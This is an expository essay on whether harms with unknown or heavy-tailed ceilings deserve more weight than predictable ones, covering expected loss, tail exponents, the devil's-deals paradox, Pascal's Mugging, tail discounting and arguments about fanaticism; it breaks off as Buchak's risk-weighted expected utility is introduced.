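# Do Unbounded Harms Deserve More Weight than Predictable, Finite Ones?

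## What makes a harm bounded, predictable or unbounded?

Some harms do about the same amount of damage every year. Road crashes, falls from ladders and drownings in swimming pools kill many people, and a government can predict roughly how many and budget accordingly. Other harms, such as epidemics and wars, do little damage in most years and a great deal in a few, and nobody knows how bad the worst could be. Ministries, insurance companies and charities must compare both kinds when they decide which risks to deal with first. The usual method is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. Philosophers, economists and statisticians disagree about whether that is enough, or whether a harm with no known limit deserves extra weight for that reason.

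The *ceiling* of a harm, written H, is the largest size it can reach. For example, if an insurance policy pays out at most $1 million, the insurer's loss on it has a ceiling of $1 million. A *bounded* harm has a known ceiling that is modest compared with what is at stake overall. An *unbounded* harm has no known limit short of the most its cause could do, but it need not be infinite. A harm is *predictable* when past data allow a close forecast of its total over some period, such as a year.

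### Expected loss, and two harms to compare

*Expected loss* is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an online essay on decision theory, has an example that uses gains instead of losses. One charity is certain to save one person, and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. The second charity will probably save nobody, but its expected number of lives saved is ten (1% of 1,000), compared with one for the first. The standard theory of choice under risk therefore recommends the second charity.

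Suppose harm A kills 1,000 people every year, while harm B has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 5 million people and otherwise kills nobody. B's expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year, five times A's. But if the years are independent, a person who lives to eighty has a 92% chance of never seeing B happen. The chance that B never happens in a thousand years is still 37%, and by then A will have killed a million people. Someone who estimated B's annual death toll from a century of records would have about a 90% chance of finding no deaths and putting the toll at zero.

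Strictly speaking, B has a known probability and a known ceiling of 5 million deaths, though that is far too many to count as modest. Real harms like B usually have neither, so they are harder to reason about. A ceiling also applies only to a given period. Harm A cannot kill more than 1,000 people in a year, but over 5,000 years it kills as many as B does at once.

### Why the road toll is easy to forecast

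Road deaths behave much like harm A, on a larger scale. *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026), from the World Health Organization (WHO), reports 1.16 million of them worldwide in 2025. The 21% refers to deaths per head of population. The number of deaths fell by only 9% between 2011 and 2025, according to *WHO new data* by the road-safety charity iRAP, although more than a billion vehicles were added to the world's roads in that time.

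NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety agency, gives total US traffic deaths for every year from 2014. The lowest total is 32,744, in 2014, and the highest is 43,230, in 2021, about a third more. The estimate for 2025 is 36,640. A forecaster who repeated the previous year's total each year from 2015 to 2025 would have been wrong by about 5% on average, and never by more than 10.8%.

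The yearly total of road deaths is predictable in a large population because random variation grows more slowly than the total. Suppose each of N people has a small chance p of dying on the road in a given year, and one death doesn't affect anyone else's chance. The expected number of deaths is Np, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that number, is about √(Np). For 39,254 deaths, the American total for 2024, the standard deviation is about 198, or 0.5% of the total. Random variation is proportionally larger when the numbers are small. The agency estimates that between 2024 and 2025 deaths fell by 28.8% in Rhode Island, from 52 to 37, and rose by 26.5% in Hawaii, from 102 to 129, while the national total fell by 6.7%.

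Even the national total, however, varies more than it would if accidents were independent. It rose by 4,223 from 2020 to 2021, about fifteen times the standard deviation that chance alone would give for the difference between two such years. Something must have raised many of the individual risks together. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Le nombre de décès sur les routes américaines a baissé* (2026), a French translation of a Reuters report, blamed the pandemic, when roads were emptier, some drivers thought the police were less likely to write tickets, and some were more likely to drive after drinking or taking drugs at home. A shared cause can therefore make the forecast wrong, but here the error was only about a tenth, because riskier driving causes more crashes without making one crash set off the next.

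When each case of a harm can cause more cases, as with contagion, √(Np) no longer describes how much the total varies. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020), a technical book by a former options trader, compares a neighbour who drowns in his pool with a neighbour who catches COVID-19. The infection raises other people's chance of infection, but the drowning does not raise anyone else's chance of drowning.

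### Predictable harms can be unbounded, and bounded harms unpredictable

Being able to forecast a harm is different from knowing its limit. Pool drownings are both predictable and bounded, because the yearly total is steady and no single accident can kill more people than a pool holds. A plane crash is bounded but unpredictable. Nobody can say whether a given airline will lose an aircraft next year, but Taleb puts the toll of such a crash at between 100 and 400 people, and the number of seats limits the deaths on board. An epidemic is neither predictable nor bounded in any useful sense, since a disease can kill a handful of people a year for decades and then kill millions.

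The remaining combination is a harm that is predictable yet unbounded, which can arise when an agent controls the harm. An occupying garrison, for example, might execute about twenty townspeople every year. That record predicts next year's executions well as long as the garrison's orders stay the same, but it doesn't show how many people the garrison could kill under different orders. That number is the ceiling, and it depends on the garrison's soldiers and weapons. The executions are less reliably predictable than drownings because a single decision could change how many people are killed.

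People can easily mistake a steady record of past harms for a limit on future ones. Taleb gives the example of a town that builds its levees to withstand the worst flood on record. That flood was worse than any before it, so a planner who used the same rule before it happened would have built the levees too low.

### Heavy tails and the tail exponent

Statisticians describe harms such as epidemics by the shape of their *tail*, the part of a probability distribution that covers rare and extreme events. When a distribution has a *heavy tail*, rare, very large events make up much of the total. Taleb, who prefers the terms "fat" or "thick" tails, illustrates the difference between thin and heavy tails by picking two people at random. Height has a thin tail, so if their combined height is 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. Wealth has a heavy tail, so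 if their combined wealth is $36 million, the most likely split gives almost all of it to one of them.

The simplest formula for a heavy tail is

P(loss exceeds x) = (L/x)^a, for any x of at least L,

where L is the smallest loss counted and a is the *tail exponent*. Each doubling of x divides the probability by 2^a, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. In an illustration of Taleb's, 1 person in 62.5 is richer than $1 million, 1 in 250 richer than $2 million, and 1 in 1,000 richer than $4 million. Each doubling divides the proportion by four, so a is 2.

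If a is greater than 1 and there is no ceiling, the mean loss is aL/(a − 1). The formula is harmless when a is 2 or 3, but the mean climbs steeply as a approaches 1, and at 1 or below it is infinite. With L set at 1,000 deaths, the figures are these:

| Tail exponent a | Chance that a loss exceeds 1 million deaths | Mean loss, with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 2,000 |
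| 1.5 | about 1 in 32,000 | 3,000 |
| 1.1 | about 1 in 2,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | infinite |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 32 | infinite |

Losses that are all finite can still have an infinite mean. The St Petersburg game, an old puzzle that *Tiny probabilities of great value* also discusses, shows how this happens. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected prize is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, which is 1 + 1 + 1 without end. Each doubling of the prize halves the chance of winning at least that much, which is the pattern of a tail exponent of 1. With a smaller exponent, the terms grow instead of staying level. Any ceiling on the prize, however high, makes the mean finite, but its value then depends on where the ceiling is.

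Even a finite mean can be impossible to estimate in practice. Taleb calculates that thirty observations are enough to stabilize the average of a thin-tailed quantity, but that about 10^11 are needed for one that follows the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land. He finds that 92% of observations fall below the true mean under this pattern, which has a tail exponent a little above 1. The average of a short record will therefore usually be too low, so a harm with such a heavy tail cannot count as predictable.

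Published figures can refer to either of two exponents, so a reader comparing them should check which one is meant. The formula above concerns losses greater than a given size, but some researchers report the exponent of the probability density, which describes losses of about that size. The density falls off as x^−(a+1), so its exponent is a + 1. A density exponent of 2.5 therefore means a tail exponent of 1.5, and the mean becomes infinite at a density exponent of 2, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 1. A reader who mistakes a density exponent for a tail exponent can conclude that the mean is finite when it is infinite.

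### Four meanings of "unbounded"

In its strongest sense, "unbounded" describes an *infinite loss*, an outcome that is infinitely bad, such as eternal torment. If such an outcome has any probability above zero, the expected loss is infinite, so two such harms have equal expected losses even if one is much more probable. The St Petersburg game is not unbounded in this sense, because every prize is finite and only the expected payoff is infinite.

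More often, people use "unbounded" to mean a *finite loss with an unknown ceiling*. The available water limits how large a river's flood can be, but the town behind the levee does not know how high the largest flood would reach. Better hydrology could in principle determine that height.

When the cause is an agent, the *ceiling depends on capability*, meaning what the agent could bring about if it tried. In the garrison example, researchers might find the limit by taking an inventory of the garrison's weapons, but they will not find it by studying past executions. The limit rises when reinforcements arrive, even if nobody's intentions have changed and the yearly toll is still twenty.

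Finally, some writers use "unbounded" to mean that *badness grows without limit* as a harm gets larger. This claim about value doesn't settle how large any actual harm is. The number of people who could be killed at any one time is limited to everyone alive, now about eight billion. Someone can accept that limit and still think that, if more people existed, each further million deaths would add as much badness as the last. Someone else can think both that badness approaches a limit (a view called *bounded disvalue*) and that the number of possible victims, counting all future generations, has no known limit.

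An unbounded harm, as defined earlier, is one whose maximum size is unknown or determined by an agent's capability. Such harms are common, and they raise a practical question even for people who don't believe infinite losses are possible.

### What "special weight" can mean

Someone who says that harm B deserves more weight than harm A may mean only that B has a higher expected loss, say 5,000 deaths a year rather than 1,000. *Special weight*, in the strict sense, is any weight given to a harm beyond its expected loss. Much of the case for worrying about rare disasters concerns only expected loss. Taleb, for instance, attacks commentators who thought it foolish to worry about Ebola because only two Americans died of it in 2016. He replies that if a newspaper reported that two billion people had suddenly died, Ebola would be a far likelier cause than diabetes or smoking. That is a good objection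 to using last year's count as an estimate of expected loss. But a reader could accept all of it and still reject special weight altogether, because it gives no reason to think that a death from Ebola counts for more than a death from diabetes.

We can test whether someone gives large harms special weight, beyond their expected losses, by making the expected losses of A and B equal. If B would kill 1 million people instead of 5 million, its expected loss is 1,000 a year, the same as A's. Someone who goes by expected loss alone will then be indifferent between preventing A and preventing B. Anyone who still wants to prevent B first is giving large harms special weight. If that weight is a factor of two, they will prefer to prevent B until its toll drops to 500,000.

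On a much stronger view, very large harms take absolute priority, and no quantity of smaller harms can outweigh them. A programme that lowered the yearly chance of the original B from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,001 would save about five lives a year in expectation. On the absolute view, it would come before the complete prevention of A, which would save a thousand. That is hard to accept for a harm like B, which kills 5 million of some eight billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild. It is less obviously wrong when the harm is *ruin*, a loss from which there is no recovery, so that no later gains can make up for it.

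## Must a tiny chance of a vast harm outweigh a certain, limited one?

Ranking options by expected loss gives no special weight to anything, yet it can come close to giving vast harms absolute priority. If badness has no limit, then for any certain loss and any probability above zero, some harm is bad enough that even so small a risk of it has the greater expected loss. It would then be worth accepting a million certain deaths to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently terrible harm. Many philosophers call this view *fanaticism*, and others call it *recklessness*. "Recklessness" suits gains better than harms, since a person who is "reckless" about harms will accept almost any certain loss to make a vast harm slightly less likely.

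Few people find the view attractive, but the alternatives are not much more appealing. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, using a story about a series of bargains with the devil.

### The devil's deals

A dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. The man accepts, and the devil offers him a hundred years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by another 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years of happy life, but it works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and he dies that night.

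Each exchange looks good, since ten times as many years seems well worth a 0.1% fall in the chance of getting them. Yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. One response is to accept that the last ticket is better, which is *recklessness*. Another is *timidity*, which is to say that one of the exchanges was a mistake because, at that point, no increase in years, however large, could make up for a slight fall in probability. The remaining response is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That means giving up *transitivity*, the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

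The only options are to accept timidity, accept recklessness or reject transitivity. If timidity is false, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability. A finite number of these trades leads from certainty to any probability above zero, so by transitivity the final long shot is better than the certain payoff, which is recklessness. The argument doesn't depend on the 0.1% figure, because smaller reductions only require more steps.

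Giving up transitivity has a well-known drawback. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, but the first ticket to the last, would pay a little for each exchange and then pay again to get the first one back. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, though they think a reader could reasonably become more confident in it.

### The same bargains with harms

Beckstead and Thomas note that the trilemma also arises for losses. Suppose a patient is certain to suffer one year of severe pain. A 99.9% chance of ten years of pain, with a 0.1% chance of none, seems worse. A 99.8% chance of a hundred years seems worse again, and the series continues as before:

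| Exchanges made | Years of pain | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

If every exchange makes the patient's prospects worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then the last row is worse than the first, and the patient should choose a certain year of pain over the risk in the last row. That risk is so small that if all eight billion people alive took it once a second, the harm would happen to one of them about once every 21,000 years.

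A patient who rejects this conclusion but keeps transitivity must be timid about harms. If the break came after the 1,000th exchange, for example, the patient would willingly swap a 36.77% chance of 10^1,000 years of pain for a 36.73% chance of any longer period, however long.

Beckstead and Thomas find recklessness and timidity about equally hard to believe, but they think their objections to timidity are especially strong in the case of harms. Timidity is easiest to defend if value has a limit, and some philosophers think that extra years of happy life would eventually add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this, and they doubt even more that badness has a limit, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Their argument relies on intuitions about quantities that nobody can picture, so it is far from conclusive, but no better intuition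 supports the opposite view.

The series also needs a harm that can keep growing, which deaths among people now alive cannot do. Starting from 1,000 deaths, tenfold increases pass eight billion at the seventh exchange, when the probability is still above 99%. Even if we compare only expected losses, 1,000 certain deaths outweigh any risk to the present population with a probability below 1 in 8 million, because 8 billion divided by 8 million is 1,000. In general, a risk with a maximum loss of H cannot outweigh a certain loss x unless its probability is greater than x/H. People therefore need to know the maximum loss to work out which probabilities are too small to matter.

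### Recklessness and unbounded badness

Let D(x) be the badness of a loss x, and suppose people should compare risks by expected badness, so that a loss y with probability p counts as p × D(y). Badness is *unbounded* if, for any loss x and any number n, some finite loss is more than n times as bad as x. Beckstead and Thomas prove that, on this assumption about risk, recklessness is true exactly when value is unbounded. The proof for losses is as follows.

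Suppose that badness is unbounded, and take any certain loss x and any probability p above zero. Some loss y is then more than 1/p times as bad as x, so D(y) > D(x)/p. Multiplying both sides by p gives p × D(y) > D(x), which means that the risk of y is worse than the certainty of x, as recklessness requires.

For the converse, suppose recklessness is true. Take any loss x and any number n greater than 1. Some loss y is so bad that a 1/n chance of it is worse than the certainty of x, so D(y)/n > D(x). Then D(y) > n × D(x). Since n can be arbitrarily large, badness is unbounded.

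Someone who accepts expected value can therefore avoid recklessness only by putting a limit on badness. If the limit is M, a certain loss with badness d is worse than any risk with a probability below d/M. For example, if nothing can be more than a million times as bad as one death, one certain death is worse than any risk with a probability below one in a million. A limit on badness has much the same effect as a ceiling on the harm itself, but it is an ethical claim rather than a factual one.

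Many familiar theories of value contain no such limit. On the most natural utilitarian view, harming twice as many people to the same degree is twice as bad, however many people there are. Beckstead and Thomas add that caring about equality, or giving priority to the worst off, does not automatically impose a limit. A different attitude to risk does not always remove the problem either, since risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the next section explains, still leads to recklessness unless utility is bounded.

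### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's Mugging

The problem is much older than the devil's deals. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that one should believe in God because of the possibility of an infinitely good reward in heaven. Later versions of the argument use only finite rewards, and *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) recounts their history.

In 1713, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed a form of the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected prize. He thought that no sensible person would give even 20 coins to play it. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli, who published the game in 1738, answered that extra money matters less to people the more they have. This answer works for the original prizes but not for larger ones. If the usefulness, or utility, of money grows with the logarithm of the amount, prizes of 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of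 the one before, make the expected utility infinite again. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that such a game can always be constructed unless utility has an upper limit.

Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), which grew out of informal discussions among Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, uses only a single finite reward. In Kosonen's version, a stranger asks a passer-by for a small sum of money and promises to use magic to provide 10^18 happy days in return. If the money is worth one happy day to the passer-by, paying has the higher expected value whenever the chance that the stranger is honest exceeds 1 in 10^18. If the passer-by thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger may promise more. A stranger could similarly exploit someone who is reckless about harms by threatening 10^18 days of torture.

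Some philosophers and economists reply that the passer-by has misjudged the probabilities. Peter Baumann argues that the probability of the stranger keeping his promise should fall faster than the promise grows. Robin Hanson points out that if a great many people exist, very few of them can control what happens to all the others, so the chance of being in such a position should fall in proportion to the number of people at stake. Kosonen answers that her stranger offers extra days to the passer-by alone, and that having so much control over one's own future is less surprising. Even if Baumann and Hanson are right about muggers, the paradox remains, because the devil's deals come with stated probabilities.

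### Should distant events matter?

The case for recklessness does not depend on expected value. Suppose an official must choose between a policy that is certain to kill one person and a policy with a 10% chance of killing eleven. Meanwhile, on a distant planet that the official cannot affect, a disaster has a 10% chance of killing nobody and a 9% chance of each toll from one to ten. Suppose too that the distant disaster kills nobody in exactly those cases where the risky policy would kill eleven. The chances of each combined toll are then as follows:

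| Total deaths, here and far away | With one certain death | With a 10% risk of eleven deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The risky policy moves one percentage point of probability from one death to eleven and changes nothing else, so it is plainly worse. This judgement rests on *stochastic dominance*, the principle that an option is worse if it is at least as likely to reach every level of badness and more likely to reach some. If events on the distant planet should not affect the official's choice, then a 10% risk of eleven deaths is also worse than one certain death when the official ignores the planet.

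The same construction works for smaller probabilities. With a distant disaster that could kill up to a million people, it shows that a one-in-a-million risk of 1,000,001 deaths is worse than one certain death. The argument extends to even smaller probabilities if the number of deaths is larger, and the result is recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas devised the argument from distant events. This simpler version, which uses deaths instead of happy lives, follows Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021).

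A timid official must therefore say that events in another galaxy can change which policy is better on Earth. In the version for harms of an extreme case from Beckstead and Thomas, one risk threatens a trillion times as many people as another, with a trillion times the probability. A timid person has to deny that the first risk is worse, only because of uncertainty about lives that neither option affects.

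In the official's case, the distant disaster was linked to the policy's outcome. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), makes an argument that needs no such link. Suppose a safe option offers a certain small benefit and a risky one offers a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous benefit. Nobody knows how well life went for the people of the ancient Indus Valley, so the total value of their lives could fall anywhere in a vast range. The safe option lifts the overall total past a given mark only if the Indus Valley total falls just short of it. If the possible totals are spread widely enough, with heavy enough tails, this is less likely than winning the enormous benefit, whatever the mark. Once the overall total includes the Indus Valley, the risky option therefore stochastically dominates the safe one.

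Now suppose archaeologists could find out exactly how life in the valley went. Their findings would be fixed facts about the distant past, which presumably should not affect a choice made today. Whatever they found, a person who rejects recklessness would then deny that the risky option is better. On this view, the risky option is better before the research, even though everyone can see that it will not be better afterwards. Wilkinson thinks accepting this is more absurd than accepting recklessness.

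Russell finds neither argument persuasive, because the general principles behind them lead to contradictions. *Separability* is the principle that events unaffected by a choice should not influence it. It seems hard to deny, but Russell uses the St Petersburg game to show that it conflicts with stochastic dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives. Suppose game W has a ½ chance of creating 2 happy lives, a ¼ chance of creating 4, a ⅛ chance of creating 8, and so on. Games X and Y have the same chances but create one fewer life in each case, so W is better than either. By separability, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy is then better than playing X here and Y there.

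The outcomes of X and Y can depend on the same coin tosses as W, plus one extra toss. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. Each game still has the right chances on its own. But X and Y together always create exactly twice as many lives as W, so two copies of the better game are no better than two copies of the worse one.

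Wilkinson's archaeological argument has a similar flaw. It assumes that if an option would not be better no matter what one learned, it is not better now. Yet recklessness implies that some gambles, like the St Petersburg game, are better than each of their possible outcomes. Suppose someone compares the ordinary game with an independent version that adds one life to every outcome. The improved version is better by stochastic dominance. But once it has been played, it will have created some finite number of lives, which is worth less than the ordinary game not yet played. Since this is true whatever the result, Wilkinson's assumption implies that the improved version was never better. This contradicts stochastic dominance, so his premises cannot all be true.

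The official's choice involves only finitely many outcomes, and Russell accepts that separability could be true when restricted to such cases. That would rescue the argument for recklessness. But he asks whether there is any reason to believe the restricted principle that would not also support the general one, and he leaves the question open. The argument still has some force, but much less than it first seemed to have.

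Another of Russell's results leaves room for treating gains and harms differently. He proves that people who accept stochastic dominance, the principle that known, unaffected facts about distant places should not alter a choice, and some weaker assumptions about risk and value must be reckless about gains or reckless about harms, but not necessarily both. In one of his examples, each extra happy life adds less value than the one before, and the total approaches a limit. The same formula, extended to unhappy lives, makes badness grow without limit. Someone who found this convincing could refuse the devil's bargains for happy years and still make almost any sacrifice to avoid a tiny risk of suffering, if the suffering were great enough. But a mirror-image formula limits badness and leaves goodness unlimited, so choosing between the two requires other grounds.

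### What recklessness costs

Someone who is reckless about gains as well as harms may accept enormous harms, although recklessness about harms looks like extreme caution. Kosonen imagines Satan offering to toss a heavily biased coin. If it lands heads, he will create an unimaginable number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then he will repeat the offer. Even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers, over about a billion years, the chance of ever seeing heads is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Satan can make the prize large enough to make up for the tiny chance of winning it, so people who maximize expected value without any limit on how valuable an outcome can be accept every time and almost certainly suffer for a billion years.

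Infinite outcomes raise a further problem. If a tiny chance of some finite amount of suffering is worse than a certain loss, the same chance of endless suffering must also be worse than that loss. Any chance of an infinite harm, however small, would therefore outweigh any finite harm. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the corresponding problem for gains with a future civilization that is almost sure infinite value is impossible. It could build an excellent finite utopia, but if its members were reckless, they would probably devote nearly all their resources to the search for infinite value, and continue even as their doubts grew. Today the practical difference may be smaller, because protecting humanity's long-term survival might serve both finite and infinite ends.

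### Putting a limit on badness

People who want to avoid these conclusions can hold that disvalue is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. Kosonen explains that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utilities to be bounded, but the view is harder to accept in ethics. It also gives the largest harms less weight than their number of victims would suggest, rather than special weight.

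Suppose that badness has an upper limit and that each billion victims halves the remaining distance to it. One billion victims are then half as bad as anything could be, and two billion are three quarters as bad. After 30 billion, all later victims together, however many, add at most about 1.3 times as much badness as the first victim.

Kosonen illustrates the problem with a coin toss. Under one option, heads brings a large number of unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. Under the other, heads brings a much larger number of unhappy lives and tails gives two people lollipops. If the smaller number of unhappy lives is already close to the limit, the second lollipop can outweigh all the extra misery. Kosonen considers this ethically untenable. The objection is serious because there seems to be less reason to stop a possible disaster from getting worse the more terrible it already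 is.

The limit also makes present choices depend on the remote past. On the scale above, suppose historians are 99.9% sure that 30 billion people once suffered terribly, but cannot rule out that someone forged the records and nobody suffered. One policy will save a million people from similar suffering if the records are genuine, and another will save one person if they are forged. The second policy is better on this scale, because a million victims on top of 30 billion count for less than a thousandth as much as one victim in a world that has had none. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar example about a utopia with a doubtful history. In such cases, a limit meant to stop people from giving unlikely possibilities too much weight leads them to do so.

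A person who is confident that badness has a limit may still be reckless. Suppose she is 99% sure of this but thinks there is a 1% chance that badness grows without end. Beckstead and Thomas consider the proposal that people should use expected utility for uncertainty about ethics, as they would for uncertainty about facts. They add the condition that if every theory a person takes seriously ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the person. A theorem of John Harsanyi's then implies that her overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities in the different theories. If one of those is unbounded, so is the sum, however small its weight, and she is reckless. Following whichever theory one thinks most likely to be true is one way to avoid this result, so the argument may be a reason to reject the proposal rather than accept recklessness.

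### Ignoring very small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Kosonen reports that Bradley Monton has more recently argued that people ought to do this, and that Nicholas Smith has argued that they may. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would rule out all the devil's tickets after about the 11,500th, and it would probably let people ignore the mugger as well.

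The result of applying this simple rule depends on how people divide up the possible outcomes. Suppose a dam has a 1-in-1,000 chance of bursting, and if it bursts it is equally likely to kill any number of people from 1 to 1,000. The chance of a burst is well above the threshold, but the chance of each exact death toll is only one in a million, so someone who lists the tolls separately will ignore the danger. Dividing up time causes the same problem. Harm B's yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is only about 1 in 365,000 on any given day, so a minister who considers the risk one day at a time would never act on it.

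Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, *tail discounting*, which sets aside both extreme ends of the range of outcomes except to break ties. With the same threshold, it sets aside a loss if the chance of one at least that large is below 1 in 100,000. The dam is no longer a problem, because the chance of at least 500 deaths is about 1 in 2,000 however finely we divide the possible death tolls.

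The threshold is still arbitrary, though. A long shot with a probability of 0.000011 is hardly less objectionable than one with a probability of 0.00001, yet a large enough payoff can still make the first outweigh anything. Worse, a chance of human extinction just below the threshold would count as less bad than a chance of a single death just above it. Beckstead and Thomas do not think this view of harms is tenable.

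Tail discounting also has the greatest effect on the heavy-tailed harms that give rise to the question. For a harm with a tail exponent of 3, the worst 1 in 100,000 events account for less than 0.05% of the expected loss, so ignoring them barely changes it. For an exponent of 1.1, they account for about 35%.

Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 independent decisions each carry a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%, and with 500,000 decisions it is over 99%. A society whose members ignored each risk separately would almost certainly suffer a catastrophe. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) connects this objection with a more general proof that does not depend on any particular method of discounting.

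Suppose someone thinks that saving one life for certain is always worth raising the probability of a disaster by 1 in 1,000, however many people the disaster would kill. She faces 1,000 certain deaths, and will draw one ball from an urn of 1,000 numbered balls. She is offered one trade for each ball. Each trade saves one of the 1,000 lives for certain, but kills 1,001 other people if its ball is drawn. She accepts every trade. Together the trades prevent the original 1,000 deaths, but 1,001 other people die whichever ball she draws, so she has exchanged 1,000 certain deaths for 1,001.

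Her preferences form a circle, because she also prefers 1,000 certain deaths to 1,001. Tarsney proves that the only other ways to keep a general rule against such small changes are to deny that a certain better outcome is preferable to a certain worse one, or to claim that outcomes cannot always get better or worse. He thinks people who dislike recklessness should instead accept that some safe options cannot be ranked against some risky ones. They could then refuse many long shots, so long as their earlier choices didn't commit them to accepting later ones. This avoids the circle but gives a ministry or charity little help deciding what to do.

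### How small are the probabilities in practice?

Real catastrophes can be far more likely than a win on the devil's last ticket. Two world wars and an influenza pandemic each killed millions of people in the first half of the twentieth century, so 1% would not be a far-fetched estimate of the chance of another disaster on that scale in the coming century.

The rival views hardly differ about harms like B. Its yearly probability is a hundred times the threshold of 1 in 100,000. The bounded scale used above, on which each billion victims halves the distance to the limit, reduces the badness of B's 5 million deaths by less than 0.2%. The views diverge for larger harms, since on the same scale eight billion victims count for less than a fifth of what they would if badness were proportional to their number. But none of these thresholds would exclude a 1% risk, and nobody needs to be reckless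 to take it seriously.

But the puzzle can return when people ask what their own efforts achieve. Tarsney points out that someone who donates to reduce the risk of human extinction usually makes a very small change to a probability that is not small. Tail discounting doesn't help in such a case, because if the risk of extinction is 50%, someone who discounts the tails will pay as much for a minute reduction in it as someone who maximizes expected value. Bostrom estimates that a future civilization could support at least 10^52 lives in digital form. If there is a 1% chance that he is right, lowering the risk of extinction by 10^-30 is worth 10^20 lives in expectation. A donor who accepted this reasoning would choose that reduction over saving everyone alive today.

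Larger reductions in risk don't need such enormous numbers to justify them. If there were a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill everyone, lowering that chance to 0.9% would save 8 million people in expectation, counting only those alive now.

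## Should very large harms count for more than their expected size?

The figure of 8 million comes from counting each of the eight billion deaths equally and multiplying the total by a probability. Someone who thinks this gives too little weight to a vast harm could object to the first step, arguing that a death is worse when many other people die in the same event, or to the second, arguing that the worst outcomes should get more weight than their probabilities.

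### Is the millionth death worse than the first?

If harm B kills 1 million people instead of 5 million, it has the same expected loss as harm A, 1,000 deaths a year. If both harms strike at random among eight billion people, each person's chance of dying in a given year is 1 in 8 million from A and the same from B, so nobody has a selfish reason to prevent B first. Death also seems no worse for the person who dies if 999,999 others die too.

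Few people would say that the millionth death matters less than the first, but saying that it matters more has strange results. Suppose the badness of an event is the square of the number of people it kills. An accident that kills 100 people is then as bad as 10,000 accidents that kill one person each, so a safety authority should accept 9,999 separate deaths to prevent it. With an exponent of 1.2 instead of 2, the authority should still accept 251. The rule also requires a definition of "one event", because a year's road deaths worldwide could count either as one catastrophe larger than B or as about a million small accidents.

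Large disasters, however, have effects that small ones lack. A town's hospital can stay open if a disease kills one in a hundred residents, but if half of them die, others may die too because nobody is left to treat them or keep the water running. Frank (2017) discusses this problem in climate economics in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*. Economists who assess safety rules put a price on preventing one death, called the value of a statistical life. The economist Martin Weitzman suggested a similar figure for civilization as a whole, and Frank asks whether it should equal the sum of the values of the lives or include something more.

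The largest such effect is the loss of future generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, supposes that humanity could otherwise survive for a billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time, and that it would recover from the smaller war within a thousand years. On these assumptions, the smaller war eliminates about 8,000 billion years of human life. Killing the last 1% eliminates more than 9 billion billion further years, over a million times as much.

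On this view, the last 80 million deaths are the worst because nobody can live afterwards, not because those victims matter more. Many philosophers would dispute the figure because it counts people who would never exist as a loss. But someone who accepts it can still go by expected loss alone. Parfit's comparison, like the hospital example, is a reason to count all the consequences of a disaster, but it leaves open whether the total should get extra weight.

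### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The other way to give vast harms more weight is to change how the calculation uses probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory, which weights each outcome by its probability. In the most developed alternative for risk-averse people, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may also consider where an outcome ranks among the possible ones.

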